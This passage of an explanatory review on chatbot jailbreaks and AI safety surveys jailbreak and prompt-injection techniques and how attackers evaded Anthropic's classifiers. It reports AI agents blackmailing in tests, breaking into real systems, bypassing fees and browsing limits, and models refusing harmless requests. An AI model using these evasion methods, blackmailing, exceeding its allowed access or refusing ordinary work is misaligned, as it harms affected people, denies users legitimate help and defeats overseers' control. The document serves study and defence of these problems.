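The arms race also involved fewer people than the coverage might suggest. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak, but 632 of them did so only once. Just 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days.

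Separate filters helped little in 2023. OpenAI's own moderation filter reduced the average jailbreak's success rate on GPT-3.5 by about 9 percentage points, and two other publicly available filters reduced it by 3 and 2 points. OpenAI's filter did better against the single most effective prompt, cutting its success rate by 43 points, but the prompt still worked more than half the time.

### Anthropic's classifiers

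The filters improved considerably. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary English, called the list a constitution, and had a language model generate many examples of both. They translated and reworded these examples and disguised some with known jailbreaks. They then used the examples to train one classifier to check what the user typed and another to check Claude's answer as it appeared, so the system could cut off a harmful answer partway through.

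Checking the chatbot's answer helps against attacks like the one from Carnegie Mellon, which adds a string of gibberish to the prompt. The gibberish may confuse the chatbot, but the forbidden answer is usually still in readable English, so a separate classifier can recognise it.

The researchers were mainly trying to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. They reasoned that a single answer would be of little use to an untrained person trying to make a weapon, who would need accurate help at many steps and could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

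Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate, nobody had answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was a software bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

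This early version also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical one, which they tested with automated attacks about chemical weapons. Claude refused 14 per cent of these jailbreaks without the classifiers and more than 95 per cent with them. On real traffic, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one message in 260, and they added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. This small increase in refusals was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people had spent thousands of hours attacking.

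A year later, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a replacement for that design and reported two main ways attackers had got past the old classifiers. They scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, innocent-looking text, or they got Claude to answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the question. In the new design, one classifier reads the question and answer together.

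The researchers paid people to attack each version and counted serious breaks, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the usual detail.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Attempts per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

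The ratios are rough because there were few breaks and the researchers changed the prizes and questions for the last test. Outside the prize programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though it took substantial effort.

The final version makes its first check by reading Claude's internal state, which the computer has to calculate anyway. It flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, some of which may have been real attempts at misuse. The earlier system added about 3,800 refusals per million. The final version also needed only a fortieth of the computing that the single combined classifier did. That classifier had used about 50 per cent more computing than the original pair, so the final version probably adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

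In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on this version, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. This standard is easier for a defence to meet than the one Anthropic used in 2025, which required only half that detail from a successful attack. But the system needs little computation and seldom blocks harmless requests, so it avoids two of the three faults that had kept defences for image systems out of use. It doesn't fully avoid the third, because it covers only the subjects in its constitution and so would not stop Vock's racist article.

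### Twelve defences that failed

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported much bleaker results. They attacked 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but the group broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

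The gap arose because many of the original researchers had tested against a fixed collection of old attacks, and almost any defence looks good against attacks its designers already know about. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence by trying a prompt, looking at how the system responded and improving the prompt. Two of the defences tried to stop prompt injection by making the user's real instructions more prominent. As few as 1 per cent of the standard attacks worked on them, but over 95 per cent of the adapted ones did.

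One defence against jailbreaks added an optimised instruction to the prompt. It failed 98 per cent of the time against attacks written by another language model that had learned from its own failed attempts. One successful attack presented the request as research for a spy thriller, a tactic Reddit users would have recognised in 2022. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who together succeeded in every scenario.

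The researchers assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they tested each defence by itself. They would not call a defence secure if it could be broken at all, even if that took a cluster of processors a day. This is the usual standard in computer security. By that standard, Kolter's 2023 remark was still correct two years later.

This standard is less useful for deciding how much to worry about a particular attacker, who has limited time, money and skill.

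### One success in a hundred attempts

Some arithmetic shows why a high block rate isn't enough. Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of them falls as the attempts add up:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (block rate)^(number of attempts)

If each jailbreak attempt has a 99 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

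| Attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an attacker makes ten times as many attempts, the developer has to cut the share that gets through to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same. That may take years of research, while the attacker may only have to leave a program running overnight. So limiting the number of attempts can help as much as improving the filter.

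Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If a company closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker facing a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of success before losing the account. He would need about 20 accounts to raise that chance to 63 per cent. Bans work better when accounts are hard to replace and the company can tell when the same person is opening them.

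Monitoring also makes failed attempts risky for the attacker, because the company may detect any of them. Even a successful attack may stop working if staff notice it and block the method. A person who needs ten different answers, at an average of 100 attempts each, will have to make about 1,000 attempts unless he finds a universal jailbreak. That is one reason Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

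Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that has failed will probably fail again, and someone who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Anthropic's prize programme gives a more realistic idea of the numbers. An ordinary customer who sent Claude 50,000 questions about weapons would stand out clearly.

A careful attacker could first practise on an open model, which runs on the attacker's own computer, where no company can count the failed attempts. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reported in September 2026 that jailbreaks found on small open models still worked on leading commercial ones. This transfer between models was the most surprising part of the 2023 attack, and three years of work on defences had not ended it.

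### From ten minutes to seven hours

If attackers can nearly always succeed eventually, the time they need is a better measure than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems before and after release, has measured that time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, supports both parts of the story reporters told in 2023. The institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, and these attacks got answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

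But some models had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use an already public method on the earlier system. For the later one, experts had to spend more than seven hours inventing a new method. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

These figures come from the best-defended subject. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also described large differences between companies. His team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours for others. Some systems could still be broken with simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up, and some harmful requests worked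 without a jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in a public competition, a model's score on a hard science test had almost no relationship to its resistance to attack. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into its defences, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can do anything about jailbreaks.

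By mid-2026 the differences between companies were, if anything, more obvious. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers were already using, so the weaker models could be better protected without a scientific breakthrough.

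A model that resisted jailbreaks in one test could still fail in a longer or better-funded one. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation on advanced AI that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) listed pausing model launches among the voluntary steps the company had taken. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to work on alignment.

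Amodei wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He thought good choices could make the risks very small, but never "precisely zero". The later evidence on jailbreaks shows something similar. This view is also convenient for a company that sells AI models, though the pause in releases presumably cost Anthropic money. As models become more capable, a single failure could do more harm, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.

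### Chatbots that run on a company's computers

The prediction "soon patched" was right about individual prompts for closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, though "soon" could mean anything from a few days to most of a year. The company controls the only copy of a closed model, so a fix reaches every user at once. The prediction was wrong about jailbreaking in general. Futurism's update never came, and people are still finding new methods four years after the first DAN prompt.

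"Unfixable" was right in the strict sense that Kolter probably intended. Nobody has shown how to build a chatbot that no prompt can jailbreak, and by the end of 2025 the UK's testers had broken into every system they tested. But the word was misleading if readers took it to mean that defences were pointless. Anybody could once copy a universal jailbreak from a website. For a few of the most dangerous subjects, at the companies that have tried hardest, finding one now takes an expert a day's work or more. Much less has changed for insults and sexual role-play, partly because companies have made less effort to prevent them.

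WIRED's August 2023 headline said that no one knew how to stop the attack. That was fair at the time, but it is no longer true for the weapons questions that worried officials most.

### Models that anyone can download

The situation is quite different for models with downloadable weights, or parameters. Metz mentioned the argument over Meta's decision to release such models mainly because the researchers had used open models to attack closed ones, but the open models had a more serious problem of their own.

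The description "soon patched" is wrong for jailbreaks of downloaded models. When someone finds one, the developer can publish a better version of the model, but the old copies will still work as they did before. The developer can't ban users or see what they type, and users can switch off any filter that came with the model.

An attacker with an open model seldom needs a clever prompt, because cheap retraining can remove the model's refusals altogether. Davies estimated that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and the UK AI Security Institute found that experts broke open models about as quickly as they broke the least well-defended closed ones. "Unfixable" is close to the truth for open models, at least when the defence relies on the model withholding information it has learned. The main hope is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien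 and colleagues did with biology, but the institute thought it was still unclear how well this would work in practice.

Open models also limit what better filters on closed models can achieve. In 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in ability. If a closed model can help somebody make a weapon, an open model with no working filter may be able to do the same within a year. The institute argued that strong defences are still worth having because they delay this, giving governments and others time to prepare. A filter that takes an expert seven hours to break may not stop a determined attacker, but it can keep most people from using a new and dangerous ability until open models catch up.

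## Does a successful jailbreak show that a model is misaligned?

The hours, attempts and dollars needed for a jailbreak measure how hard it is for a user to get a forbidden answer. Much of the early coverage treated that difficulty as the measure of AI safety in general. Looking back on ChatGPT's first year, Gizmodo described safety measures that "would refuse to answer certain prompts" and concluded from the jailbreaks that AI companies seemed unable to control their tools. The blogger Mowshowitz likewise wrote in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022) that ChatGPT tried to be "safe" by refusing.

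In December 2022 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made fun of the routine on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. As he described it, a company releases a chatbot that is supposed never to say anything offensive, journalists trick it into doing so, and they publish an article announcing that the AI loves racism. The company then withdraws the chatbot or promises to do better.

Readers who learned about safety from such articles would judge a chatbot by whether someone could make it say something forbidden. That test misses several failures the same outlets reported.

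### Four kinds of failure

It helps to sort the cases by who, if anyone, was trying to make the chatbot go wrong.

| Kind of failure | Example | Who was trying to cause it | Should the chatbot have refused the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets round the rules | DAN | The user | Often |
| A third party plants text | Mark Riedl's web page | The third party | No |
| Biased answers to plain requests | Piantadosi's programs | Nobody, or partly the user | Sometimes |
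| Hostility in ordinary use | Sydney | Nobody, or partly the user | Rarely |

"Misuse" is too strong a word for some of what people did with DAN. Vice found that it would argue for dictatorship, but also that it would swear while adding 1 and 1. Alex Albert told Metz that he used jailbreaks to get imitations of Hemingway. ChatGPT would write these without a jailbreak, but he thought the jailbroken versions were closer to Hemingway's concise style.

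Riedl's hidden text was a mild case, because it gave Bing's chatbot a false fact about him rather than an order. He had first seen the trick used by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor, and it resembles an old way of manipulating search engines. "If I want to cause chaos, I guess I can do that," Riedl said. The chatbot had no reason to refuse a question about him, but it needed to be more sceptical of what it read.

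Piantadosi's prompts fall between two kinds, since ChatGPT should have refused to write a program that decides whom to torture. ChatGPT showed bias somewhat more clearly when a reporter for The Intercept asked it for a program to score air travellers. He asked for the unforgiving perspective of Homeland Security, which may have invited a harsh answer, but the article doesn't suggest that he mentioned nationality. ChatGPT's example still gave an invented Syrian a higher risk score than an invented American who had visited Syria and Iraq.

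The Sydney case is also mixed. Sydney described a shadow self because Roose asked about one, but it also declared its love for him when he asked about rakes. The question about rakes was harmless, so refusing to answer it would not have fixed the problem.

Less dramatic faults also appeared without an attacker. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, mentioned that ChatGPT insisted 47 was larger than 64. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, chose a similar fault as his first example of misalignment in current systems. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), he pointed out that ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when challenged.

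### The case that a jailbroken model is obedient

When ChatGPT played DAN, it was doing what its user had asked. Ouyang and colleagues had mostly tried to make InstructGPT follow its user's intentions. By that standard alone, a model that drops its rules when the user insists is well aligned, and its fault is that it does too little to resist misuse.

In 2022 and 2023, people seem to have assumed this view more often than they argued for it. OpenAI came close to it when it said it might ban users who kept asking for forbidden content, which puts the blame on the user. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten thought that AI could cause mass death without turning on people, by doing what a murderous "idiot" told it to do.

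The DAN jailbreak differed from misalignment because it was no threat to people who had not asked for it. Dung similarly distinguishes technologies that people misuse, where a human has to be involved, from a misaligned AI that pursues harmful goals itself and might work against attempts to contain it. DAN looks much more like misuse.

### The case that it is an alignment failure in miniature

Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, nevertheless counts jailbroken ChatGPT as misaligned. He defines a system as aligned if it has the goals its designers want it to have. He uses "goal" broadly, so that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps us predict what it does. ChatGPT explained how to make a petrol bomb to users who set up a game of pretend, which OpenAI didn't want it to do.

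An unwanted result does not prove misalignment, however. A chess program that keeps losing may be trying to win and just be bad at chess. So Dung has to show that ChatGPT was able to do what OpenAI wanted, and he gives three reasons to think so:

1. Writing without racial prejudice seems no harder than the fluent writing that ChatGPT already managed.
2. A more capable model sometimes behaves worse, because it picks up subtler patterns in its training text, including prejudiced ones.
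3. Small changes to a prompt can greatly improve an answer, which suggests that the model had the necessary knowledge all along.

These arguments fit some jailbreaks better than others. When Chua and colleagues gave open models DAN prompts, the models detected the harm, at least crudely, and complied anyway, which fits Dung's account. When the request was hidden in computer code, the models may have failed to recognise it, which looks more like the bad chess program.

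Dung considers ChatGPT misaligned even if it tried to produce answers that human raters would like, as OpenAI had trained it to do. He argues that OpenAI used the ratings only as a means to get text that was helpful, honest and harmless, while ChatGPT's actual goal was probably a blend of predicting text and earning good ratings. He adds that misalignment comes in degrees, and a chatbot that tried to earn bad ratings would be more misaligned than ChatGPT.

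Bloggers and forum users argued more about control than about definitions. Alexander compared ChatGPT to an AI that Redwood Research, a safety group, had tried to train never to write violent scenes. The group had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still get round the training. OpenAI had made a much larger effort to enforce fairly simple rules, and users got ChatGPT to break them at once. Alexander wanted even readers who didn't care about offensive chatbots to notice that leading companies "cannot control their AIs".

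He also noted that ChatGPT, when asked to speak as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would explain exactly why what it was about to do was wrong and then do it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the explanation was part of the role, but it does show that a chatbot can state a rule and still break it.

Alexander also predicted that OpenAI might get jailbreaks down to the usual level of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives" could break in and everyone else gave up. Something like that has happened for questions about weapons at the most careful companies. Mowshowitz was too gloomy about such cases when he wrote of the "full futility" of adjusting a model's outputs. But Alexander expected this strategy to fail for an AI that could cause a disaster with a single mistake, or for one clever enough to behave well only while people were watching. Blocking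 prompts that users have already found does not address the second problem.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about whose intentions count. Almost any successful jailbreak is a small alignment failure if alignment means doing what the developer wants, but most are not if it means doing what the user wants. Christiano and Dung both define alignment by the designer's wishes. Christiano therefore counted helping users to break the law as misalignment, but he thought the main reason to work on alignment was the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at 10 to 20 per cent.

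Whether a model can be jailbroken seems to tell us little about what it will do when nobody is trying to trick it. Sydney misbehaved with users who asked ordinary questions. People jailbroke ChatGPT every day, but it was mostly polite to everyone else.

Stopping jailbreaks doesn't necessarily make a model better aligned, either. Dung distinguishes alignment from control: a person may do what you want because he shares your goals or because you have forced him to. Anthropic's classifiers are a form of control. When they cut off an answer about chemical weapons halfway through, Claude itself hasn't refused to write it. A model that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak could have the same goals as one that takes ten minutes, but a better filter.

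### Guardrails as censorship

Other people thought the refusals were the problem. On 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted on Twitter that the pressure to censor AI would far exceed the pressure on social media. The next day he listed AI regulation, ethics, safety and censorship and wrote, "They're the same thing." Two minutes later, according to The Intercept, he added, "Censoring AI = censoring people." The blog Chicago Boyz collected the first two posts.

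Andreessen made the argument at greater length in June 2023, in an essay of almost 7,000 words. He accused a small group of "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on a technology that would soon control everything else (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). He thought that restricting even "egregiously terrible" content would lead to demands for more restrictions. But he gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far, and he accepted that any platform must limit some speech, such as incitement to violence, so the argument is about which limits to set and who should set them.

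The creator of DAN 6.0 made a smaller version of the same complaint to Vice. He wanted to expose what he saw as political bias, help programmers by revealing ChatGPT's failures, and remind people that there was always a way round "freedom restricting rules". Right-wing influencers were calling ChatGPT "woke", and Elon Musk complained about training AI to be woke and talked of building a rival called TruthGPT.

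Vice answered that the chatbot had "simply been prevented from lying and spreading harm to marginalized communities". This was too generous to OpenAI, because ChatGPT still made things up and its restrictions also interfered with a basketball forecast. Piantadosi told The Intercept that he didn't think the word "censorship" applied to a computer program, and that there were plenty of harmful programs nobody should want to write, such as ones that help commit fraud. That is a good answer to the claim that software has a right to free speech, but Andreessen's complaint was about the effect on people who use it.

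### Hidden judgements and needless refusals

The censorship complaint is strongest when it concerns judgements that users cannot see. A few dozen contractors and the researchers who instructed them shaped InstructGPT's behaviour, and when ChatGPT followed, few of its users could have known what its raters had been told to prefer. Chicago Boyz added that a search engine offers several links, whereas ChatGPT gives a single answer and so "acts as an oracle". Users of a search engine that favours one side can at least scroll down to other results.

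Some people who worried about alignment took this seriously. A commenter under Christiano's post wanted OpenAI to state prominently in ChatGPT that the chatbot followed the company's "selection of raters", so that annoyed users would blame the company and not the idea of steering a model. Another feared that if only a few companies could afford to train leading models, they might gain more cultural power than universities, the press and social media have now. Christiano thought people were exaggerating AI censorship and that other limits on free speech mattered more. OpenAI has since published the rules it tries to teach its models, which partly addresses the complaint about secrecy.

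The complaint about needless refusals has better evidence behind it. Alexander showed ChatGPT refusing to admit that men are taller than women on average, which he called choosing "the inoffensive lie". He explained it as a conflict between sounding helpful, telling the truth and avoiding offence, all of which raters probably rewarded. Penalising unhelpful answers makes a model more likely to invent things, and penalising inventions may make it more likely to offend. Careless training could keep replacing one of these faults with another indefinitely.

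Nguyen and colleagues later found needless refusals in other models, and one version of GPT-3.5 refused to do a simple sum when it was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt. Refusals to discuss lock-picking, basketball or arithmetic look more like a model overgeneralising from its training examples than a political programme. ChatGPT could still be politically biased as well. CNBC found that it declined to praise Donald Trump except as DAN. DAN's answers can't settle the question, because ChatGPT was playing a part. Testing for bias would require making the same request about politicians of both parties many times.

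Dung separates the technical problem of getting a model to do what its designers want from the ethical problem of whose values it should follow. If OpenAI wants a refusal that a user resents, the two disagree about values, but the model is working as designed. A refusal that nobody at OpenAI wants is misalignment, in the same modest sense as a successful DAN jailbreak. OpenAI admitted in February 2023 that some of ChatGPT's refusals were mistakes of this sort. Andreessen was therefore partly wrong to equate safety with censorship, because better alignment methods would remove many of the refusals that annoyed people.

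### The fear of a backlash

Christiano had worried about this confusion from the start. He wrote that if companies presented very cautious chatbots as triumphs of alignment, frustrated users might come to associate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". In his view, solving the technical problem would leave developers free to make different choices about sexual content or political opinions, and customers free to choose between those developers.

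The comments under his post suggest that the confusion had already begun. One reader wrote that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" so quickly that nobody had noticed. Another wrote that Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on data without sexual content, and that the new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the filter had removed too many pictures of them. This commenter knew of at least one person who had bought a machine with four expensive chips to train a model without the restrictions.

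Andreessen equated AI safety with censorship only three days after ChatGPT came out, so cautious chatbots can't have done much to form his view. He had not changed his mind by December 2024, when, according to UnHerd (2024), he said that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning and cited a Google chatbot that had drawn historical figures as the wrong race.

Christiano proposed keeping alignment research separate from arguments about what companies let their chatbots say. The researcher Stephen Casper shared Christiano's worry about a backlash but objected to the idea that work on existential risks is unrelated to work on present systems. Alexander also wanted people who disliked racist chatbots and people who feared deadly ones to work together, because neither group could get what it wanted from a company that didn't know how to control its models.

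### Misbehaviour without a jailbreaker

One of Christiano's readers asked how a program that only produces text could "take over" anything. The reply was that people had begun using the text as commands for other software. Metz had noticed early examples in April 2023, when people were letting chatbots help book travel and restaurants. A model used in this way is called an agent, and its most serious failures may not involve saying anything forbidden.

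The blackmail dilemma that Kutasov and colleagues used to test their training came from a 2025 study of what Anthropic called agentic misalignment. The study found bad behaviour in models from many companies. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, though nobody had told it to play a villain. The researchers had designed the situations to tempt the models, so this figure doesn't measure how often an agent would resort to blackmail in real work. Even so, a test that counted refusals of forbidden requests would have missed the behaviour.

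Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably prevent it from resorting to blackmail in tests. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the basic training consisted mostly of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, and the model improved faster on the test dilemmas once the researchers added system prompts and descriptions of tools. In another, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the material was unrelated to the test. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in these tests. Anthropic still says its checks cannot rule out every situation in which Claude might choose to do something catastrophic.

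Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more recent cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

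An obedient model can still do something that the people who set its task would never have wanted. In these incidents, the models kept working on their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop, but Anthropic still called their actions misaligned. When researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

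Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four groups of milder cases from the company's own tests and everyday use of Claude. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the break-ins.

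A reader used to jailbreak stories would look for a user who tricked the model and a shocking reply, and would find neither in this report. The harm came from steps that Claude took on its own initiative, and its messages could have been polite throughout. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which has little to do with refusals. In Dung's terms, this is control again, because it keeps Claude away from real websites without changing what Claude would do on them.

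Such a reader might also expect failures to be easy to notice. Jailbreakers posted their successes on Reddit within hours, but nobody has a reason to post a screenshot of an agent quietly avoiding a fee. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no others as serious.

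## What did the public and governments come to expect of AI safety?

Jailbreak stories may have taught readers to look for the wrong kind of failure, but that is only a guess. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of these stories on people's beliefs about AI. Polls record what people think, and official documents record what governments asked of AI companies, but we can't tell from either how much of this came from reading about jailbreaks like DAN.

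### What a before-and-after poll would miss

If a poll had found Americans much more worried about AI safety in December 2023 than in November 2022, jailbreak stories would be one possible reason among many. During that time, millions of people tried ChatGPT, Michael Osborne and many others called for a pause in AI training, and leading researchers and executives warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises research by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that news about AI also became more common and more negative after ChatGPT came out.

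It wouldn't help much to compare people who remember a jailbreak story with people who don't. Those who remember one probably follow technology news more closely, so their views may have differed to begin with.

A randomised experiment could tell us more. Researchers would give one group a news story about DAN and another an equally long story about ChatGPT that didn't mention jailbreaks. To compare explanations, they could write versions of the DAN story that attributed the jailbreak to a bug, bad training data or a hidden self but were otherwise identical. Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as whether an update could fix the problem and how likely a chatbot is to misbehave when nobody is tricking it. The researchers would ask again a month later, since short-lived opinions have little effect on politics.

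*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this. It analysed the answers of 815 Americans surveyed before and after reading some articles. Four of the five groups read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that made the technology sound more or less human. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

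The wording made little or no difference to most of the views measured, including confidence in safety testing. This is some reason to doubt that phrases like "evil twin" changed many minds by themselves. But the articles contained no villains, and reading a few pages once is very different from seeing headlines for months.

The fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The testing data were about 37 times as likely if the group's views had changed as if they hadn't. However, Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about testing in the two surveys, so the questions, rather than the articles, may have made the answers gloomier. The articles also described far more serious dangers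 than a chatbot swearing.

### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Punya Mishra analysed the full data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The table gives the answers to two of the questions, though Mishra lists only the top three for the first.

| Question | Answer | Share |
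|---|---|---|
| How did AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing what words should come next | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

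Reporters and the experts they quoted repeatedly said in 2023 that chatbots predict the next word. Two and a half years later, 28 per cent of Americans polled chose that answer from four options, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Regular users of AI did no better, at 27 per cent. This doesn't show that the articles failed to inform their readers, because many respondents had probably never read one, and 42 per cent had never used a chatbot.

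The one-third of respondents who thought programmers had written rules held a view much like the one behind the phrase "lines of code" in Lawfare, but they may not have got it from the press. Most software does consist of rules that somebody wrote, so this is a sensible guess for anyone who hasn't heard otherwise. Older people were more likely to make it.

None of the press explanations closely matches the database answer, although Luis Ceze's phrase about a "lookup of words" could have suggested it. If a chatbot found its answers in a database or a script, the company could delete the bad ones, and any forbidden answer would mean the company had been careless. People who believe chatbots work this way might reasonably expect much more of an update than OpenAI could deliver.

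Some of these beliefs may not be very firm. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes interviews with people in the United States and India who lacked clear words for how chatbots produce language and used words like "thinking" and "reading" instead. When polled, such people have to pick one of the pollster's answers, and may never have considered any of them before.

### Whether people think ChatGPT is conscious

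Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked Americans whether AI could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. About two-thirds attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and the other 33 per cent attributed none.

Thirteen months later, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* put the question to about 410 people, on a scale from 1 to 100. This time 43 per cent chose no consciousness at all, and the others' ratings averaged about 37, well short of certainty. Most people in both studies declined to rule out that ChatGPT is conscious, but it would be misleading to report that most people think it is. The apparent shift towards scepticism is also uncertain, because the later study added a task in which people could take ChatGPT's advice. Those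 who thought it more conscious took its advice slightly less often.

When experts told reporters in February 2023 that Sydney had no feelings, they were therefore addressing a possibility that many people took at least slightly seriously. Neither study shows whether these people imagined a hidden self that resented its rules, which is a much more specific belief than thinking ChatGPT might feel something.

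### What the jailbreakers believed

People who attacked chatbots had their own explanations for what they were doing. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them by video between December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google staff, academics, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men.

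They had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, four called it prompt injection, and only two called it jailbreaking. Reporters confused these terms in the following months, but the community they were writing about hadn't settled them either.

Inie and colleagues also collected their interviewees' metaphors. The most common was a fortress, as when people talked about getting around walls or finding a back door. The press's "guardrails" draws on the same picture, which fits a separate filter better than it fits safety training. The next most common was an object that can be pushed around and backed into a corner. Two people compared the model to a cake. One of them first described an "ethics layer" on top, then corrected himself and said the developers had baked it in. The cake is closer to how safety training works. A few people spoke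 of the model as a captive or servant, which resembles the idea of a true self held back by rules.

Others preferred not to explain it. One interviewee liked to call prompts spells and models demons because the words reminded him that he was "messing around with things you don't understand". He thought this kept him honest about how much he knew.

The interviews finished before DAN 5.0 and Sydney made the news, so the interviewees did not get these metaphors from the coverage of February 2023. People like them may have influenced the coverage instead, since reporters went on to quote them. The study shows which ideas were circulating but not how common they were, because the researchers wanted a range of views and deliberately avoided counting most of them.

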